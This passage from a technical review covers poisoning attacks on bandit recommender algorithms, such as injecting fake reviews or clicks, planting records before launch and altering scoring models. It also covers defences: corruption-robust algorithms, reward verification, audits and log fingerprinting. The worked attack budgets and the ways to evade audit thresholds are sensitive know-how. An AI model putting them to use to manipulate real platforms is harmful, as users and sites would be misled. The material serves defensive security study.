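Most of the attacks described so far require access that few outsiders have, because the attacker must rewrite the click log, intercept traffic between the site's programs, or replace an article on its way to the reader. Opening an account is much easier. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, give the example of an app that recommends restaurants. An attacker can't keep overwriting the ratings of thousands of real customers, but can register fake customers who post reviews. The attacker in their model therefore adds false records without changing any genuine ones.

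### Adding records instead of changing them

A false record pairs an arm with a reward that a real user could have given, such as a click or a one-star rating. The bandit treats it like any other record, updating the arm's average and adding one to its count.

This attacker can't erase a genuine click or enter an impossible reward such as −50. But fake customers can review any restaurant, including one the app has never recommended to them, whereas the attacker studied by Jun and colleagues could alter only the reward of the arm the bandit had just picked.

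Not every site lets fake users choose which article to respond to. Yahoo's Today Module learned from responses to the highlighted article, so a fake reader could click on that article or ignore it, but couldn't click on another to promote it. In the earlier example, 99 students have seen each article, with 20 clicks for A and 10 for B. If fake students could record clicks on B directly, 15 clicks would put B ahead. If they can only ignore A, and the site updates after every visit, the site shows B only after 44 fake visits in a row. Someone who could rewrite the log had to change 11 records.

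### The suppression principle

The attack lowers the rivals and leaves the target alone. Let $\hat\mu_t$ and $\hat\mu_r$ be the recorded averages of the target and a rival, and let $n_t$ and $n_r$ be their numbers of records. Zeng and colleagues proved that if

$$\hat\mu_r \le \hat\mu_t - 2\beta(n_t) - 3\sigma\delta_0,$$

then UCB is very unlikely to pick the rival again before round $e^{n_r\delta_0^2}$. Here $\beta$ is the same error margin for averages that Jun and colleagues used, and $\delta_0$ is a positive number that the attacker chooses.

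The proof uses the slow growth of the exploration bonus. In round $s$ the rival's bonus is $3\sigma\sqrt{\ln s/n_r}$, which stays below $3\sigma\delta_0$ until round $e^{n_r\delta_0^2}$. Until then, the rival's UCB score can't reach even the target's average, so the bandit doesn't pick the rival and gets no genuine rewards to correct the rival's average.

The attacker waits until a rival has $\ln T/\delta_0^2$ records, so that the suppression lasts for all $T$ rounds, and then adds enough fake records with the lowest possible reward. With $\sigma = 1/2$, $\delta_0 = 0.2$ and a million rounds, the attacker waits for 346 records. If the rival averages 0.8 and the target 0.6, and we ignore the error margin, the rival's average has to fall to 0.3, which takes 577 fake records with a reward of zero. Nine such rivals would take about 5,200 fake records, or half a percent of the rounds.

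This works badly when rewards are low. A recorded average can't fall below zero, so the right-hand side of the condition has to be positive. For an article with a click rate of 3%, $\delta_0$ must then be below 0.02, and the attacker would have to wait until the site had shown every rival more than 34,500 times. With ten arms and these settings, the main theorem assumes that the lowest possible reward is at least 5.7 below the target's mean, which is impossible for clicks. Zeng and colleagues relax this assumption to a condition that has to hold only when the attacker adds the records.

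### Ten films and a million rounds

The test of the attack used ten films from MovieLens, with simulated rewards of 0 or 1 drawn at each film's average rate. The target was the least popular film. Over a million rounds, UCB picked it 99.68% of the time. Nearly all of the remaining 3,200 or so rounds were probably the waiting period, since 346 showings for each of the nine other films account for 3,114 rounds.

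When the same false records arrived at random times, the bandit picked the target only 0.02% of the time. By the time most of them arrived, the bandit had presumably shown the popular films so often that the extra zeros barely changed their averages. A fake user therefore does far more damage when an arm has been shown only a few times than it does later.

A sudden burst of bad reviews might set off a filter, so a second version of the attack adds at most ten records per film at a time. The attacker calculates how long the rival will stay suppressed and adds the next batch before then. This version also reached 99.68%. Against Thompson sampling, both versions reached 99.99% with fewer than 18 false records on average, but the rewards in that test had a standard deviation of only 0.05.

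Both versions assume that genuine feedback comes only from the bandit's own recommendations, but diners also find restaurants by walking past them. If genuine reviews of a suppressed restaurant keep arriving at a steady rate, they dilute the false ones. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker may then have to add records in proportion to the number of rounds. Their bandit also accepts every record without filtering.

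### Planting the records before launch

If a site uses a warm start, an attacker can act before the first real reader arrives. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng and colleagues study an attacker who can add false records to the starting log but do nothing after launch. The attacker tries to make UCB pick the target in every later round with high probability, using as few false records as possible.

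The number depends on how far the target's true mean reward lies above the lowest possible reward. When it is very close to the minimum, the cheapest successful attack needs a number of records proportional to

$$T^{2/3}(K\ln T)^{1/3}$$

for $K$ arms and $T$ rounds. When it is well above the minimum, the number is proportional to $K\ln T$. Going from a million rounds to a hundred million multiplies the first quantity by about 24 and the second by only 1.33. Both are sublinear costs.

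The threshold between the two cases is around $(K\ln T/T)^{1/3}$, which is 0.065 for $K = 20$ articles and $T = 10^6$ rounds. A news article's click rate of 3% is below that, so click data tend to fall in the case where the attacker needs more resources.

The attacker also needs evidence that the target is well above the minimum before using the smaller attack. With ten arms and the confidence level from the tests, the attacker needs about 130 genuine records averaging 0.5 before its cautious estimate rises above zero. The starting logs in the film tests held only five records per film.

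### Why the target needs false clicks of its own

Suppose no real user clicks on the target. The bandit shows it in every round after launch, so real users' non-clicks lower its average click rate. To keep that average at $\rho$ until the last round, the attacker needs about $T\rho$ false clicks.

A rival's average can't go below zero, and its bonus is added to that average, so it needs about $9\sigma^2\ln T/\rho^2$ records to keep its score below $\rho$ in round $T$. If the attacker only suppressed the rivals and made no false clicks, the target's final score would be only its own tiny bonus, and each rival would need roughly as many records as there are rounds.

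The attacker therefore chooses $\rho$ to minimise the sum of both costs:

$$T\rho + \frac{9\sigma^2(K-1)\ln T}{\rho^2}.$$

For ten films and a million rounds, with $\sigma = 1/2$, this gives:

| Target's average at the end | False clicks on the target | False zeros on the nine rivals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | 699,000 | 719,000 |
| 4% | 40,000 | 175,000 | 215,000 |
| 8.2% | 82,000 | 41,000 | 124,000 |
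| 16% | 160,000 | 11,000 | 171,000 |

Raising $\rho$ by 1% requires 1% more false records that promote the target and about 2% fewer of the others. The total is smallest when these two changes cancel, which happens when two thirds of the false records promote the target. Zeng and colleagues proved that, when the target's mean is close enough to the minimum, every successful attack that uses nearly the fewest possible false records has this split.

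Their attack on Thompson sampling divides the records in the same way, but the one on ε-greedy assigns half of them to the target. ε-greedy explores at random whatever the log contains, so false records can't reduce its exploration. They only have to outweigh the rewards from random picks of a rival arm. If the exploration rate in round $s$ is $K/s$, the formula gives about 31,000 false records for ten arms and a million rounds, a quarter of the number for UCB.

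In the film tests, the cost and the split both approached the predicted values as the number of rounds grew. Zeng and colleagues also tried an attacker who stays for the whole run and changes the reward to zero whenever the bandit picks a film other than the target. After a million rounds, UCB was still picking other films nearly half the time. The target's true success rate was 1.6%, so even films with no recorded successes looked almost as good.

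### Attacking without watching the algorithm

*Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Xu, Kumar and Abernethy, 2021) describes an attacker who never sees which arm the bandit picks. The attacker sets the rewards of all arms to 0 for a first period, then sets the target arm's reward to 1 and every other arm's to 0 for a second period. After that, the attacker does nothing.

In a simulation of 50,000 rounds with two arms, whose mean rewards were 0.9 and 0.8, the attack promoted the worse arm. Against UCB, it corrupted 34 rounds in the first period and 66 in the second, 0.2% of the total. After that, the bandit almost never picked the better arm.

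Thirty-four rounds are enough. The two arms look equally bad at first, so the bandit tries each about 17 times. In this version of UCB, an arm with $n$ records gets a bonus of $\sqrt{\ln T/n}$, so 17 zeros leave the better arm with a score of 0.798. The target's true mean is 0.8, so its score stays higher even after thousands of genuine rewards.

The number of corrupted rounds grows as $K\ln T/\mu^2$, where $\mu$ is the target's mean, so the attack becomes impractical as $\mu$ approaches zero. With a mean of 0.03, each arm would need about 12,000 zeros. The warm-start attack still works when $\mu$ is near zero because it also promotes the target.

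A few fake users among many real ones couldn't carry out this attack, because the attacker has to replace every genuine reward during the corrupted rounds. But fake users could do it if they were the first visitors after a launch. For example, a hundred fake visitors could click on nothing for the first 34 visits and then click only on the target. The attacker would need to know the arms' mean rewards to choose these numbers, although Xu and colleagues also describe how an attacker who sees the genuine rewards can estimate what is needed.

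Exp3 resists this attack, although Ma and Zhou defeated it with a different one. Their attacker could wait until the algorithm picked a rival arm before corrupting a round. But an attacker who must act before the pick corrupts the round whichever arm the algorithm chooses. Corrupting $m$ rounds changes Exp3's total reward by at most $m$ and the best arm's total by at most $m$, so it adds at most $2m$ to the regret.

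*Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank* (2025) extends the method to two algorithms that choose ranked lists. In both cases, the number of changed rewards grows only as $\log T$.

### Altering the scoring model before training

An attacker who can't alter any records may still be able to change how the site turns them into rewards. Hosseini and colleagues did this to bandits that compare image generators, changing the weights of the model that scores the images. They tested the attack on two public scoring models, one that rates how attractive an image is and another that rates how well it matches its prompt. The log held 100 images from each of five generators for each of 30 prompts. For about 80% of the prompts, the attack succeeded between 90% and 100% of the time.

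The change takes little computation to find. The attacker simulates the bandit round by round and adds a constraint only when the bandit is about to choose the best generator. In the experiments, the number of constraints grew roughly as $\log T$, so the attacker had to solve only small quadratic programs.

Public weights let anyone compute such a change, but the attacker also needs the logged samples and has to get the altered model into use. The attacker could conceivably upload it as an improved version. A site that downloads a scoring model without checking its source is therefore more exposed than one that trains its own.

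### What changes when the bandit sees contexts

None of these four attacks involves reader contexts. Zeng and colleagues (2025) name contextual bandits as an open problem and note that their model leaves out user identities. Their guarantees therefore don't cover LinUCB, and their numbers don't apply directly to a personalised news page.

When the bandit uses contexts, a fake account must also resemble the target reader. In the model with separate features for students and pensioners, a thousand fake pensioners have no effect on what students see. In richer models, a poor imitation has little weight in the estimate for the target reader, and a worse one can have negative weight, which harms the attack.

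How easily a fake user can imitate a real reader depends on how the site builds its profiles. Someone opening an account can enter a false age, but has to browse for a while to build up a false history. But Yahoo's final profiles were so coarse that an account only had to look roughly like the target reader.

Unlike an altered click, a fake visit also shrinks the article's exploration bonus for readers whose vectors overlap with the fake user's. This helps an attacker suppress a rival article but makes it harder to promote a target article.

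Targeting a small group reduces the number of false records needed but can raise their share of visits. Suppose the site runs a separate UCB bandit for each group of readers, and the target group makes up 5% of a million visits. With ten arms, the warm-start formula gives about 15,500 false records for the group, compared with 124,000 for the whole site. But that is 31% of the group's 50,000 visits, compared with 12% of visits for the whole site.

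### What the attacker still has to know

An attacker using fake accounts doesn't need to alter the site's records, but may still need to read them. The 2025 attack uses every arm's current count and average to choose the injection's timing and size. A restaurant app may publish both figures next to each restaurant's name, but a news site normally keeps its click counts private, as Yahoo did.

The warm-start attacker sees the whole genuine log and knows the algorithm and the number of rounds. But when that log is small, its contents hardly affect the formula for a target near the minimum. An outsider who guessed the algorithm and the expected traffic could plan for the worst case by adding somewhat more records than necessary.

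An outsider can also learn from the recommendations. In each round of the attack in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026), the attacker adds interactions from fake accounts, looks at the lists that the recommender returns to those accounts, and uses them to plan the next round. The attacker never sees genuine users' lists, which the paper uses only to measure the attack's success. The attack targets ordinary recommenders rather than bandits, but a bandit also shows its picks to every account it serves. A fake account sees the picks for its own profile, so this approach again depends on imitating the target reader well.

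### How much feedback do people buy?

Fake feedback is common on shopping sites. He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, observed private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. On a typical day in 2020, they found about 23 such groups, with an average of 16,000 members and 568 requests each, or about 13,000 requests in total. A recruit buys the product, posts a five-star review and usually gets the money back through PayPal, sometimes with a commission.

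These recruits are harder to recognise than automated accounts because they are real people who buy real products. In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) searched Amazon's 2023 reviews for groups of reviewers and products that looked like organised recruitment. About one in eight five-star reviews from verified purchases belonged to such a group, though some of these may be honest because the estimate is based on patterns. Research published by the UK government similarly estimated that 11% to 15% of reviews in three common product categories were fake.

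Real buyers also have the purchase histories that a contextual bandit might use to describe them, so a seller who recruits people of the right age and interests does not need to fake the target profile.

He and colleagues saw sellers buy positive reviews for their own products but never negative ones for competitors. This fits the finding that an efficient attack puts most of its records on the target, but the sellers' reasons are probably more ordinary. To attack a competitor, a seller has to pay full price for the competitor's product, and any customers the competitor loses might go to many other sellers.

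Negative reviews can help the product they are meant to harm. Gu, Cao and Fang (2026), in *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, studied 58 million reviews of 40,570 apps in China's App Store. Apple had removed about 10% of the reviews, and the researchers classified 86% of the removed reviews as manipulated. Doubling an app's manipulated five-star reviews was associated with a rise of 82 places in the rankings within a week, and doubling its manipulated one-star reviews with a rise of 68 places.

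Gu and colleagues suggest that customers recognised and ignored many of the fake negative reviews, and that the extra reviews made the app more visible. In the injection attacks, by contrast, a false zero always lowers the bandit's recorded average. An attacker trying to suppress a rival on a real site might therefore make the algorithm recommend it less but make customers more likely to choose it.

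There is less evidence for fake clicks. Xu and colleagues mention click fraud in online advertising as a reason to study corrupted rewards, but don't measure it. The studies of Amazon and the App Store measure reviews and rankings. They show that people pay for false feedback on a large scale, but they don't show that anyone has used it to steer a contextual bandit.

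## Which defences limit the damage, and what do they cost?

Several bandit algorithms provably limit how many clicks a site can lose to tampering. The limit depends on the corruption budget $C$, the total amount by which an attacker changes rewards over all rounds. If every reward is 0 or 1, $C$ is the number of rewards flipped. In a typical guarantee, regret is at most what it could be without an attack, plus a term that grows with $C$.

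No algorithm can avoid the second term, because an attacker can set every reward to zero for the first $C$ rounds, and during those rounds the algorithm can only guess. A good defence still prevents the outcome described in earlier sections, where a few hundred false rewards make the site lose clicks on nearly every later visit.

### From multiplying the loss to adding to it

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced this way of measuring robustness. Its algorithm runs several learners side by side. The slower ones receive only a small random share of the visits, and so only a small share of the false rewards. When a slow learner rules out an arm, the faster ones drop it too. The algorithm doesn't need $C$ as an input, but $C$ multiplies the ordinary loss.

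In *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) gave an algorithm, BARBAR, whose regret bound adds a term for the amount of corruption, where the earlier bound multiplied by it. BARBAR works in epochs of increasing length, and the worse an arm did in one epoch, the less often it is shown in the next. The algorithm never drops an arm for good, and it ignores data from older epochs, so a false reward can't do harm indefinitely.

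Neither algorithm uses features. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) obtains an additive term for linear bandits with a fixed set of arms. Its algorithm plays the same arm vectors many times and averages the results, which a news site can't do when each visitor brings a new context. *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack, 2022) handles changing contexts by giving LinUCB a larger exploration bonus. If $C$ is unknown, a second bandit chooses among the guesses 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and LinUCB restarts after each choice. The method also covers altered contexts, but $C$ multiplies the loss again. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) makes the $C$ term additive for contextual bandits.

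The table compares the bounds for a million visits, 20 arms, ten features and $C = 100$, leaving out constants and logarithms. For the first two rows, the best arm's mean reward is 0.1 above every other arm's.

| Work | Attacker sees the pick first? | Growth of the bound | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | No | $\sum (KC+1)/\Delta$ | 380,000 |
| Gupta and colleagues | No | $KC + \sum 1/\Delta$ | 2,190 |
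| Bogunovic and colleagues, $C$ known | Yes | $\sqrt{dT} + d^{3/2}C$ | 6,300 |
| Ding and colleagues, $C$ known | Yes | $d(C+1)\sqrt T$ | 1,010,000 |
| Ding and colleagues, $C$ unknown | Yes | $\sqrt d\,(C+1)T^{3/4} + d^{3/2}CT^{1/4}$ | 10,200,000 |
| He and colleagues, $C$ known | Yes | $d\sqrt T + dC$ | 11,000 |

A site can lose at most one click per visit, or a million in total, and the two bounds for Ding and colleagues' algorithm do not limit the loss any further here. In their own experiments, which used these settings, the algorithm still had lower regret under attack than LinUCB. A variant that never restarts had even lower regret, although it has no guarantee. Such bounds describe how losses grow in the worst case and are poor forecasts for a particular site.

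### Does the attacker see the pick?

The second column of the table matters because an attacker who acts after the algorithm has picked an arm can do the same damage with fewer false rewards. In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, the attacker knows how likely the algorithm is to pick each arm but has to set the false rewards before the pick. Suppose BARBAR shows a suppressed article on one visit in a thousand. An attacker who acts before the pick has to falsify that article's reward on all thousand visits to be sure of corrupting the visit on which it is shown, while one who acts afterwards has to falsify only that visit's reward.

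The attacker in Jun and colleagues' work sees the pick before acting, so BARBAR's guarantee doesn't apply. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) shows that an attacker who has to act before the pick needs a budget proportional to $T$ to defeat BARBAR. If the attacker sees the pick first, a budget that is logarithmic in expectation is enough to defeat any algorithm whose ordinary regret is logarithmic.

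The distinction disappears if the algorithm makes no random choices, because an attacker who knows the algorithm and its data can work out in advance what it will pick. LinUCB makes no random choices, except when breaking ties.

The papers also define $C$ differently. Lykouris and colleagues add up the largest change to any arm's reward in each round, even if the algorithm picks another arm, while He and colleagues count only the change to the arm picked. The second $C$ is never larger, so a guarantee in terms of it is stronger. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) presents an earlier algorithm with weighted records, designed for an attacker who acts before the algorithm picks an arm. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, presents algorithms for bandits without context, designed for an attacker who sees the pick before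 acting.

### How weighting limits a false reward

CW-OFUL, the algorithm of He and colleagues, is OFUL with weighted regression and uses a single coefficient vector for all articles. Disjoint LinUCB fits this form if the articles' coefficients are stacked into one vector, so 20 articles with six coefficients each give $d = 120$.

When a record arrives, the algorithm first measures how unfamiliar its context is. The measure is $\sqrt{x_i^\top V_i^{-1}x_i}$, the exploration bonus without its multiplier. The record then gets the weight

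$$w_i = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{x_i^\top V_i^{-1}x_i}}\right\}, \qquad V_i = \lambda I + \sum_{j<i} w_j x_j x_j^\top,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the site chooses. A record from a familiar kind of reader counts in full, and one from an unfamiliar kind counts for less. The regression minimises the weighted sum of squared errors plus the usual penalty.

With a single student feature, $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the first student to see an article has an unfamiliarity of 1, so the record gets weight 0.1. If its reward is wrong by one click, the estimate moves by $0.1/1.1 \approx 0.09$, compared with 0.5 in ordinary ridge regression.

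More generally, a reward that is false by $c_i$ moves the estimate for a context $x$ by at most $|c_i|\,\tau\sqrt{x^\top V^{-1}x}$, because the weight cancels the record's own unfamiliarity. Adding up all the false rewards gives

$$\text{total shift} \le \tau C \sqrt{x^\top V^{-1}x}.$$

The site can therefore allow for every attack within the budget by adding $\tau C$ to the multiplier of the exploration bonus. He and colleagues set $\tau$ to about $R\sqrt d/C$, where $R$ is the noise level of the rewards, so the added term is about $R\sqrt d$ regardless of $C$. Without weights, the multiplier would have to grow with $C$, which is why $C$ multiplies the loss in the method of Ding and colleagues.

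The price of the weights is slower learning about unfamiliar readers. On visits whose records count in full, the usual argument gives a total regret of about $d\sqrt T$. On the others, the unfamiliarity values add up to at most about $d/\tau$, and multiplying by the bonus multiplier gives about $dC$. Hence the bound

$$\text{Regret} = \tilde O(d\sqrt T + dC),$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

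Both terms are close to the best possible. The first matches the known minimum for linear bandits without an attacker. An example shows why the second is hard to improve. Suppose only one of $d$ articles ever gets clicks, and an attacker erases the first $C$ clicks. The site records no clicks until it has shown that article more than $C$ times. Until then the articles all look the same in its data, so it may have to show each of the others as often.

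In the student example, ordinary regression needs 99 showings to bring the unfamiliarity of students down to 0.1. The weighted version needs about 180.

### What budget would an attacker need?

In the earlier example with click rates of 20% for A and 10% for B, an attacker captured a context-free UCB bandit by erasing 558 clicks over a million visits. A successful attack's budget couldn't grow much more slowly than this one's, because Rangi and colleagues proved that UCB withstands any attack whose budget grows more slowly than $\log T$. The result holds since UCB shows every arm at least $\log(T/2)$ times in a long run, whatever rewards it receives.

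For CW-OFUL, an attack of that size adds little to the bound once traffic is high. In this example there are two articles and no reader features, so $d = 2$. The last column gives the budget at which the bound would first permit a loss of half the clicks:

| Visits | Clicks erased to capture UCB | Increase in the CW-OFUL bound | Budget at which the bound permits losing half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 558 | 56% | 49,000 |
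| 10,000,000 | 698 | 22% | 497,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 818 | 8% | 4,990,000 |

These figures again leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so only the trend is reliable. As visits increase, the budget an attacker needs to control UCB barely grows, while the budget needed against CW-OFUL stays at about 5% of all visits.

With Yahoo's 20 articles and six reader features, the first term of the guarantee alone is $120\sqrt T$, or 120,000 for a million visits. At the click rates in the Yahoo data, a good policy would earn only about 60,000 clicks on that many visits. The guarantee becomes informative only with far more traffic or fewer coefficients.

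### When the site doesn't know the budget

The formula for $\tau$ depends on the attacker's budget $C$, which the site doesn't know, so the site has to choose a tolerated budget $\bar C$ instead. The bound is $d\sqrt T + d\bar C$ if the true budget is at most $\bar C$, but there is no useful guarantee if it is larger.

Choosing $\bar C = \sqrt T$ keeps both terms of the same order, so the site tolerates about 1,000 flips in a million visits, or 10,000 in a hundred million. A larger $\bar C$ would tolerate more flips, but it would raise the bound on lost clicks even if nobody attacks. To tolerate 49,000 flips in the two-article example, the site has to accept a bound of 100,000 lost clicks, half the clicks it could get.

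He et al. proved that a better algorithm can't avoid this. If an algorithm's regret without an attack is at most $R_T$, an attacker with a budget of about $R_T/d$ can make it lose a constant amount per visit. An attacker therefore needs only a small budget to mislead an algorithm that learns very efficiently from honest readers.

Bogunovic and colleagues found that if contexts vary randomly in every direction, a greedy algorithm with no exploration bonus has an additive bound, so the site needs neither a special algorithm nor a guess at $C$. Their test on film ratings supports this result. Over 20,000 rounds with $C = 150$, the greedy algorithm, LinUCB and Thompson sampling all recovered from the attacks. But the proof requires every showing of one arm to give information about all the coefficients. The disjoint model doesn't meet this condition, because its articles share no coefficients.

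In tests where the contexts did not change, LinUCB, Thompson sampling and the robust algorithm had similar average regret after 40,000 rounds. In the worst two of ten runs, however, LinUCB and Thompson sampling were still losing reward at a steady rate, while the robust algorithm had nearly stopped losing any.

### Newer algorithms

*Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022) extends the weighting and its guarantees to nonlinear reward models. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) bounds total regret when an attacker can replace both the context and the rewards in up to $C$ rounds. This setting fits fake visitors fairly well, since they bring a false profile and a false response. The bound assumes that the attacker chooses the context and rewards before the algorithm makes its choice.

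Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, also allow for heavy-tailed noise, meaning rewards that are occasionally enormous. This can happen when the reward is the money a customer spends, though not when it is a click. Their method does a fixed amount of work per visit, however long the log is, whereas an earlier method for both problems had to solve an optimisation over all past records after every visit. When the noise has finite variance, the bound is again $d\sqrt T + dC$. Heavier tails increase the bound. If only moments up to order 1.5 are finite, the $\sqrt T$ factor for a million visits grows from 1,000 to 10,000, and each unit of corruption adds ten times as much to the bound.

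The bounds above assume that true click rates stay fixed, which is doubtful for news. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) lets the true rewards change arbitrarily between rounds, and lets a second adversary falsify each reward after seeing the pick. Algorithms for changing rewards usually divide each observed reward by the probability of the pick. If an article appears on 1% of visits, a false click on it counts as a hundred clicks, and the attacker can save the whole budget for those visits. Di and Gu replace the division with an estimate whose sensitivity they control directly, and reach regret of $\sqrt{dT\log K} + dC$. The site must know $C$. The result also assumes a fixed set of arms, so it doesn't yet cover personalised pages.

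*Contexts can be Cheap* (2022) shows that if readers arrive as independent random draws, a site can convert its contextual problem into one with fixed arms and use any robust algorithm made for fixed arms. The resulting regret bound is about $d\sqrt T + d^{3/2}C$. Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli (2026), in *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits*, relax the independence assumption, which suits a site whose morning readers differ from its evening ones. Their method delays each reward to the learner by a number of rounds that grows with $\log T$.

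### A poisoned batch still gets through

All these guarantees apply to losses over many updates. An intruder who edits one night's log only needs to skew the next regression, which weighting doesn't prevent and can even make easier.

In the example of the two articles, each was shown to 99 students, with 20 clicks for A and 10 for B. Suppose the site uses weighted regression with $\tau = 0.1$, the value the formula gives for a tolerated budget of 15 flips. The weights depend only on contexts, so the intruder can calculate them but can't change them. The first record for each article has weight 0.10 and the last has 0.59. After all 99 records, the students' entry in $V$ is 35, compared with 100 in the unweighted regression. Flipping the last record therefore moves the estimate by $0.59/35 = 0.017$ instead of 0.010.

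If clicks are spread evenly through the log, about six flips among the latest records put B ahead, whereas the unweighted regression took 11. Six is well within the budget that the site planned for. The guarantee still holds because the larger exploration bonus brings A back at a later update, but the students see B until then.

A defence against a single batch has to act before the regression runs, or between the regression and the page.

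### Verifying some of the rewards

Rangi and colleagues let the algorithm ask for the true reward on chosen visits, through a secure channel or an audit. Their simplest scheme verifies every reward while it looks for the best arm, then shows that arm for good and ignores all later rewards. The number of verified rewards is proportional to

$$\sum_{a} \frac{\log T}{\Delta_a^2},$$

where $\Delta_a$ is the gap between the best arm's mean reward and that of arm $a$. The scheme restores logarithmic regret however much the attacker falsifies, and no scheme can do so with fewer than order $\log T$ verifications. A second version builds the checks into UCB.

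This defence needs many more verified rewards when the click rates are close. Ignoring its constant factor, the formula gives about 1,400 verified rewards for a million visits and click rates of 20% and 10%. For rates of 6% and 4%, it gives 34,500 per rival, or about 656,000 for 19 rivals. The real number may be lower, because clicks vary less at low click rates than the formula assumes.

A fixed limit on verification weakens the guarantee. If only $B$ rewards can be verified and an attacker can falsify all the others, there are cases where every algorithm loses at least a constant times $T\sqrt{K/B}$, where $K$ is the number of arms and $T$ the number of visits. With 20 arms, a million visits and 10,000 verifications, $T\sqrt{K/B}$ is about 45,000.

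The analysis ignores context, so a personalised site would have to verify rewards for each kind of reader. Verification also protects against a poisoned batch, as long as the regression uses only verified rewards and the intruder can't edit them afterwards. It doesn't stop fake users, because a secure channel delivers their clicks unaltered too.

### Smoother choices and robust regression

A bandit that always shows the top-scoring article switches to a different one even if the new top score is only 0.001 higher. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2024) presents two defence algorithms that draw on smoothed analysis and behavioural economics and achieve a competitive ratio arbitrarily close to 1.

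A simple rule, which isn't one of Zuo's algorithms, illustrates what smoothing can do. Suppose the site shows each article with probability proportional to $e^{\hat\mu/0.05}$, where $\hat\mu$ is its estimated click rate. With A at 20% and B at 10%, students see A on 88% of visits, and the site loses about 12 clicks per thousand visits compared with always showing A. After an intruder adds 11 clicks to B, students see B on 55% of visits, and the site loses 55 clicks per thousand instead of the 100 it would lose by always showing B.

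Smoothing reduces the damage from a poisoned batch, but it also loses clicks when there is no attack, and that loss grows quickly with the size of the pool. If A has 19 rivals with click rates of 10% each, the same rule shows A on only 28% of visits and loses 72 clicks per thousand visits without an attack. To reduce that loss, the site would have to use a sharper rule, which gives the attacker more to gain.

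Robust regression, which statisticians developed to keep a few bad records from dominating an estimate, works badly on its own for clicks. The Huber loss, which Tani and Futami use, counts small errors by their square and large ones only in proportion to their size. At a click rate of 3%, every genuine click is a large error, so the loss treats it the same way as a false one. With a threshold of 0.5, the Huber estimate for an article with a recorded click rate of 3% is 1.5%. For an article that an attacker has raised to 24%, as in the largest Yahoo attack, the estimate is 16%, so the poisoned article keeps its lead.

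### Auditing click rates before the update

Before it runs the regression, a site can compare each article's recorded click rate with the average. The site loses no clicks by doing this, but the check adds some delay, and staff have to spend time looking into false alarms.

Suppose the site in the Yahoo experiment, where an average article had about 12.5 clicks, holds back an update whenever any article has 24 or more clicks. This rule would normally catch the attacks that added 82 and 19 clicks, but not the one that added nine. If every article were of average popularity, chance would cause a false alarm in about one update in twenty. That rate is tolerable if the site updates nightly, but it means about 14 false alarms a day if the site updates every five minutes.

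Counting clicks separately for each type of reader makes the audit more sensitive, because the altered records belonged to readers who resembled the target. With five equal clusters, an article is shown 80 times per cluster and expected to get about 2.5 clicks in each. An alarm set at ten clicks would go off by chance in fewer than one update in thirty, and would catch nine false clicks in a single cluster about 92% of the time.

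Genuinely popular stories will set off both alarms, so the site should also compare each article with its own earlier record. An intruder who knows the thresholds can stay below them by lowering several rivals a little instead of raising one article a lot. This takes more flips, and even more if the site counts by cluster. The same audits apply to fake clicks, though an attacker can spread those over time.

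### Keeping records the attacker can't reach

Since replay on a poisoned log favours the poisoned policy, the site needs a test log that the intruder can't edit. The site could show random articles on 1% of visits, store the results in a separate system, and test each new policy on them before release.

On the Yahoo data, disjoint LinUCB earned 1.8 times as many clicks as random choice. Making 1% of visits random therefore loses about 0.44% of all clicks, or about 270 clicks per million visits at a 6% click rate. With 20 articles, about 500 of the 10,000 random visits in each million will match what a new policy would have shown, which is enough to detect a fall in the overall click rate from 6% to 3%.

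Checking one kind of reader isn't enough. The profile of medium rarity in the Yahoo experiment made up 0.065% of test visits, so the random sample would contain six or seven such readers, and probably none who saw the target article. Collecting 500 matching visits from that profile would take 15 million random visits.

Protecting the log itself has a smaller downside. The site can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of each block of records as it arrives and keep the fingerprints on another machine. If someone edits a click overnight, the block no longer matches its fingerprint, and the site can refuse to run the regression. This takes engineering work and a short check before each update, but it does not reduce clicks or learning. Of these measures, it is the most direct defence against the attack of Ma and colleagues.

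Fingerprinting can only reveal changes made after the fingerprint is created. If someone alters a reward before then, or a fake user clicks, the false click still gets a valid record. A site that discards old records also has to protect the running sums that replace them.

### Why an average guarantee doesn't protect one reader

Regret is the total loss over all visits, so a small group can get bad recommendations on every visit without adding much to it. In the first table of bounds, CW-OFUL's limit for a million visits was 11,000 lost clicks. The most frequent profile in the Yahoo test data accounts for 3.4% of visits, or about 34,000 in a million. Showing all those readers an article with a 1% click rate instead of one with 6% would lose about 1,700 clicks. For the profile of middling rarity, it would lose 32. An attacker could therefore control every recommendation to either group, and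 the regret would still be within the bound.

CW-OFUL does give individual readers some protection, because its limit on the estimation error holds for every context at once. If the attack stays within the tolerated budget, the algorithm can show an article that is worse by $\Delta$ only while

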